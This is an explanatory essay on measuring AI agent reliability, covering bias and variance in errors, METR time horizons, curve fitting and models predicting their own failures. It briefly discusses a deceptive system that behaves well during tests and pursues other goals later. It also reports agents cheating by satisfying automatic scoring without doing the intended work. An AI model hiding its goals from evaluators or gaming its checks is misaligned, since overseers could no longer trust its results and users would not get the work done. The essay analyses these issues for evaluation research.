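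RobertM objects that bias can also come from lack of ability. A small transformer that consistently misses the lowest point of a function has failed to learn the steps well enough, not adopted a different goal. If bias on these tasks mostly reflects ability, then we learn little about the goals of more capable systems from the fact that bias shrinks faster than variance.

RobertM also argues that the measurements leave out deceptive systems, which would behave well during tests and pursue other goals later. An author replied that a deceptive system would fail consistently, so its failures would show up as bias. This is true if researchers measure its behaviour after it stops pretending. But if it gives the intended answers during the test, those answers contain no error, and any occasional slips could look like variance. I therefore find RobertM's objection convincing.

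The paper's account of bias also limits its conclusion. It divides bias into how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was negligible in their tests, but they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if developers trained for the wrong thing. A very capable system could then fail consistently even if everything else in the paper is right. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified training objectives.

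The authors and their critics also disagree about how well trends in small experiments predict the behaviour of much more capable systems. One author trusts such trends more than thought experiments, arguing that they have often held from toy models up to large ones. That is a reason to repeat the measurements on stronger models, but the results across model sizes are too mixed to extrapolate.

### Repeated runs of newer agents

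No known study has replicated this one on 2026 models. Other studies published in 2026 ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks but measured different things.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined how closely agents from 11 model families followed the sequence of tools that successful runs tended to share. An agent usually repeated the same wrong path on tasks it always failed, but its path varied most on tasks it sometimes completed. On those tasks, failed runs drifted from the shared sequence gradually rather than because of one early mistake.

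*ARIA* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having it check six functions of a car's infotainment system five times each. Three functions gave identical results every time, and the one that needed the most interactions varied most. But most of the variation came from runs that ended without a verdict, for example because they reached a step limit. When the agent reached a verdict on a function, it was the same every time. With only six functions, this is at most a hint that complexity affects consistency.

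*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) suggests the opposite. It ran three models three times each and concluded that most of the remaining failures recur in every run. Three runs are too few to establish this, because a model with a 20 per cent chance of success on a task would still fail in all three runs about half the time.

More accurate agents may also be more consistent overall. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Claude's behaviour varied least over five runs of each of 50 coding tasks, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. Claude also solved more tasks than GPT-5 or Llama on a subset of ten. This is compatible with the results on error-incoherence, since an agent can vary less overall while variance makes up a larger share of its remaining error.

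Some variation is harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, across 1,140 runs by six models, agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests. Consistent choice of tools predicted success, but variation in the details did not predict failure.

### Are random errors irrational?

A random error can count against a system under bounded optimality if the budget allows several runs, because averaging the answers from E independent runs divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. One model in the table is right 90 per cent of the time and spreads its other answers evenly. Averaging eight runs would reduce its error from 0.2 to about 0.037. The model that always answers B would still have an error of 2. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, drawn from a pool of 320, the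 variance fell as predicted and the bias didn't change.

Majority voting also makes answers more consistent, but on some Checker Jumping moves the answer that won the vote was wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote among nine runs is right only 27 per cent of the time.

If the budget covers only one run, the same random error may be unavoidable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that scores from single runs of the same system differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. It also found that variation persisted when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was set to zero. This is partly because providers process requests in changing batches, which can slightly alter the calculations. Even if an operator could remove all randomness, a model that was sometimes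 wrong on a question would become either always right or always wrong on it.

Errors are harder to average out when an agent acts in the world, because it can't undo actions such as sending an email. The harness would have to combine several proposals before each action, as the harness that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi did.

Randomness can also be the best policy. In matching pennies, a player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, so a good player chooses at random. If we scored each move against the one that would have won that round, the good player would be wrong half the time, and much of the error would be variance. A commenter on RobertM's post raised a similar objection about games and added that variety is valuable in creative writing. Measuring how much of the error is variance is therefore useful only when a task has a fixed right answer.

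Consistent errors are weak evidence of a goal. People who get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong would probably answer "10 cents" again if nobody corrected them, but not because they want the ball to cost that much. A model may likewise repeat a mistake because it lacks a fact, misreads the question in the same way each time or has learned a poor shortcut. Changing the situation can help distinguish these causes from a goal, because a model with a goal should look for a new way to reach the same result.

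## What does a reliability figure say about harder tasks?

A system that succeeds on 99 per cent of easy tasks and 54 per cent of hard ones scores 90 per cent on a test where 80 per cent of the tasks are easy, because 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 54 = 90. On a test where 80 per cent of the tasks are hard, it scores 63 per cent. A customer who reads the first score but gives the system the second mix of tasks will see it fail 37 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

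A customer can't work out a system's success rate on hard tasks from its average score. Suppose 80 per cent of the tasks in a test are easy and 20 per cent are hard. An average of 90 per cent could come from a system that solves every easy task and half of the hard ones, or from one that solves every hard task and 87.5 per cent of the easy ones. A difficulty profile lists the success rate at each level of difficulty, so readers can weight the rates to match their own work.

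OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives part of such a profile for the coding agents its researchers use. In October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate was 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied much more with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and some of the difference between kinds of work may come from differences in task length.

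### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has T steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the whole task. If errors are independent, the chance of success is

p^T

If a system gets each step right with probability p = 0.9999, it completes a 100-step task 99 per cent of the time but a 10,000-step task only 37 per cent of the time. To complete 99 per cent of the longer tasks, it could make only about one error per million steps.

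The formula underestimates success if the system can repair its mistakes. If it catches and corrects nine errors in ten, its success rate on 10,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Voting on each move had a similar effect in the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. The formula can also overestimate success, because a mistake may make later steps harder. So a success rate on short tasks isn't enough to predict success on long ones, even if every step is of the same kind.

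### Time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate.

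METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times its tasks and tests AI agents on them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For the other tasks, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time that can affect its score.

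METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes people time t, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) rearranges the curve to give the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon is h at 50 per cent reliability and h × (1/4)^(1/β) at 80 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth of h if β is 0.5.

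A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

### Three curves for one model

On METR's original task set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds the first figure to 4 hours 50 minutes.

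The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simpler account of failure in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying at any moment. The 50 per cent horizon is then the agent's half-life, and its chance of success is

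S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

For Opus 4.5, this would put the 80 per cent horizon at about 93 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 27 minutes. The predicted success rate on 27-minute tasks would be 94 per cent instead of 80.

A Weibull curve is a version of Ord's curve in which the failure rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. The table compares Ord's curve, which matches only the 50 per cent horizon, with a logistic curve and a Weibull curve that match both horizons.

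| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Predicted success at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 4 minutes | 93 minutes | 4 h 49 min | 6% |
| Logistic | 7 seconds | 27 minutes | 4 h 49 min | 30% |
| Weibull | 2.5 seconds | 27 minutes | 4 h 49 min | 25% |

The three estimates of the task length at which Opus 4.5 is 99 per cent reliable range from 2.5 seconds to 4 minutes, because each depends on the shape of a curve far from the points that determine it. We therefore shouldn't conclude that the model is this reliable only on tasks of seven seconds. The predictions for 20-hour tasks also differ by a factor of five. The inputs are uncertain too, because METR published these horizons before it corrected a small mistake in its fitting method in March 2026.

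METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. To do so, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 1 per cent of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent could score only 99 per cent. An evaluator who wants to be 95 per cent confident that an agent's success rate is at least 99 per cent needs 299 successes in a row.

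### Why success can fall more slowly than expected

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours, so on this assumption they would have completed about 21 per cent of tasks twice as long, but the reported rate was 35 per cent.

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, he concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). An agent might, for example, be most likely to fail at the start, when it has to understand the task and choose an approach.

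But success can also fall slowly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the rest, and its failure rate is constant within every task. It fails 27 per cent of half-hour tasks. Its success rate is 35.4 per cent on five-hour tasks and 34.2 per cent on tasks of five and a half hours. At five hours the agent already fails nearly all the harder tasks, so its failure rate seems to have dropped sharply.

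METR's data show that tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on every task, it would have had the same result in all six attempts on only about 3 per cent of them.

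#### Using repeated attempts

Zhao proves that we can't tell from METR's curve alone whether the risk of failure falls during a task. A logistic curve with β below 1, like the one for Opus 4.5, is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

Repeated attempts provide more information about longer tasks. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. This remains true when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. If the risk rises as the work goes on, two successes at one hour are as likely as one success at a task of less than two hours, because the second hour is riskier than the first.

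For the median frontier model in METR's original data, two successes on a task were about as likely as one success on a task 1.3 times as long. In the newer data, this factor was about 1.4. All five frontier models in the original data had factors clearly below 2, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times. But when he used only the newer tasks with measured human times, none of the ten frontier models had a factor clearly below 2.

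The results therefore give some evidence of a rising risk and don't support a falling one. They could also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need for it. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart. Zhao's method also assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and that he checked the proofs.

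Differences between tasks also matter in practice. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for them changed 80 per cent horizons by about a factor of ten. He also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in all four of its attempts. On average, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 per cent horizon.

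### When models outgrow the test

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 per cent horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR estimated its 80 per cent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about 4 hours. If the failure rate were constant, the 80 per cent horizon would be more than 5 hours.

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The set contains 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the point where its success falls to 50 per cent lies beyond the data, so the estimate of that point depends mainly on the assumed curve.

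The result can also depend on how METR scores attempts where the agent cheats, meaning that it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that choice, and doesn't consider these figures robust. A horizon that counts cheating as success isn't useful to an operator who needs the work done.

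In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

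#### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats its estimate of how long each task takes a person as exact, although some estimates come from very few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. If METR's estimates were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

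METR also leaves out failed attempts when it measures how long a task takes people. Suppose three people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six. The measured time is two hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence about the rate of progress than about what a particular model can do.

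### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

A task that takes people longer isn't always harder for a machine, as the calculator that overflows on six-digit numbers shows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Drew Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests METR's scale on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time people need doubles. The paper instead estimates the relationship from the data, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30.

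A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. A forecaster who treats these improvements as equal could be badly wrong about how long the next improvement will take.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that, in practice, the time a task takes people predicts well whether AI models succeed at it. Models at the time succeeded on almost all tasks that took people less than four minutes, but on fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours. METR also excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, which avoids some cases where a long task is made up of easy parts.

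This is a good defence of using human time to compare models on the same set of tasks. But human time can be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed on a particular task, as GPT-5's results at around two hours show. The scale also doesn't carry over from one field to another. The original tasks all involved software or research, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, such as self-driving. METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

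#### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in ordinary work. Using data from Google and OpenAI, he estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Forecasters who extrapolate from a general capability index get horizons 41 times longer than his estimate for Google and 33 times longer than his estimate for OpenAI.

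The two sides measure human time differently, which accounts for part of the gap. METR's testers are new to each task, so METR warns that its times are probably longer than a professional would need for equivalent work in their own job. Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold. A tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three or four times.

Differences in the work could explain the rest. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while requests at a company may be vague and depend on earlier conversations. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Naam is right that a horizon from a benchmark can't serve as a reliability figure for a workplace, but some of the horizons in his comparison are extrapolated rather than measured.

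### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Two tasks can take people the same time for different reasons. Suppose one needs specialist knowledge but little reasoning, and the other needs a long chain of reasoning but only common knowledge. A model with broad knowledge and weak reasoning will probably succeed on the first and fail on the second, but its average score and time horizon don't show this difference.

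In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed rating tasks on several "General Scales" at once. They wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating how much a task demands of an ability or a kind of knowledge, and had a language model apply them. They could then use a tested model's results to estimate the level of each demand at which that model starts to fail.

For example, suppose a model usually succeeds on tasks that require knowledge up to level 5 and reasoning up to level 3. If a new task is rated 4 for knowledge and 2 for reasoning, the model will probably succeed. If the task is rated 2 for knowledge and 5 for reasoning, the model will probably fail, even though it has more than enough knowledge. An average of the ratings would not show this, because strength in one ability may not make up for weakness in another.

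Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on items from 63 kinds of task. A predictor based on the demand ratings was more accurate about which items a model would get right than predictors based on the question text. Its advantage was greatest on kinds of task and benchmarks absent from its training data. This matters for harder tasks because operators often want to know how a model will do on work that has no test results.

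The method's prediction may still be wrong if the rater misunderstands a task, for reasons unrelated to the model being tested. Ratings also describe only the task, not the budget or harness, so evaluators would have to remeasure a system's abilities after a large change in either. Most benchmark questions are much shorter than an agent's work over several hours, where a system can fail because small errors accumulate as well as because a single demand is too high.

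### What else reliability includes

Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time. The first always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while the second has an 80 per cent chance on every task. If a user needs an agent to succeed at a task five times in a row, the first will manage it on 80 per cent of the tasks and the second on only 33 per cent.

The second agent may still be more useful if someone can check its answers. With one retry after each failure, its success rate rises to 96 per cent, while the first agent's doesn't change. The first agent is better if the user can learn which tasks it fails and give those to somebody else. The user can't tell from an average score which of these arrangements will work.

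*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measures several properties besides accuracy: whether an agent gives the same result when run again, whether it copes with small changes to its instructions or surroundings, whether its confidence matches its success, and how much harm its failures cause. Engineers of safety-critical machines already separate properties like these. Across the models in the study, large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so a model with a higher score isn't necessarily more dependable in every other way.

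Consistency, the first of these properties, is related to error-incoherence but also covers repeated success. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, even though it has no errors to divide into bias and variance.

### Can a model tell when it will fail?

A model that recognises tasks beyond its ability can be useful even if it often fails on them, because it can decline them. Suppose a success is worth 1 point, a failure loses 4, and declining a task scores 0. If p is the chance of success, the model should attempt a task only if

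p − 4(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be more than 0.8.

The system from the beginning of this section has a 99 per cent chance of success on easy tasks, so it earns an average of 0.95 points on each one. It has a 54 per cent chance on hard tasks, so it loses an average of 1.30 points on each one it attempts. The table shows its average score per task if it attempts everything and if it declines the hard ones.

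| Mix of tasks | Success rate if it attempts all | Points if it attempts all | Points if it declines hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy | 90% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 80% hard | 63% | −0.85 | 0.19 |

To decide well which tasks to attempt, the model needs a separate estimate for each one. If it gave every task in the first row a 90 per cent chance of success, its estimates would be calibrated, meaning right on average, but it would attempt all the tasks and score 0.50. It also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail.

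Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that language models could learn to estimate how likely they were to answer a question correctly. The estimates were useful on the kinds of questions the models had trained on, but less well calibrated on new kinds. This is a serious weakness if operators use a model's confidence to decide whether to give it unfamiliar work.

In 2025 Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked language models to predict their success before and during a task. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell to some extent which tasks they were more likely to complete. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at telling which these were, although the Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on.

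The researchers also let models decline tasks when failure was costly. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many tasks. In the example above, a model that thought it had an 85 per cent chance on the hard tasks would expect to gain 0.25 points from each but would lose 1.30 on average. Some models became less overconfident after seeing their earlier failures and then made better choices, but others didn't.

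An operator can correct some of this overconfidence using past results. If a model has succeeded on 60 per cent of the tasks where it predicted a 90 per cent chance of success, the harness can use 60 instead, and decline those tasks if the threshold for attempting them is 80. But the 60 per cent figure is an average over past tasks. If the new tasks are harder, the true rate may be well below it, so the operator has to measure the rate again on tasks of the new kind.
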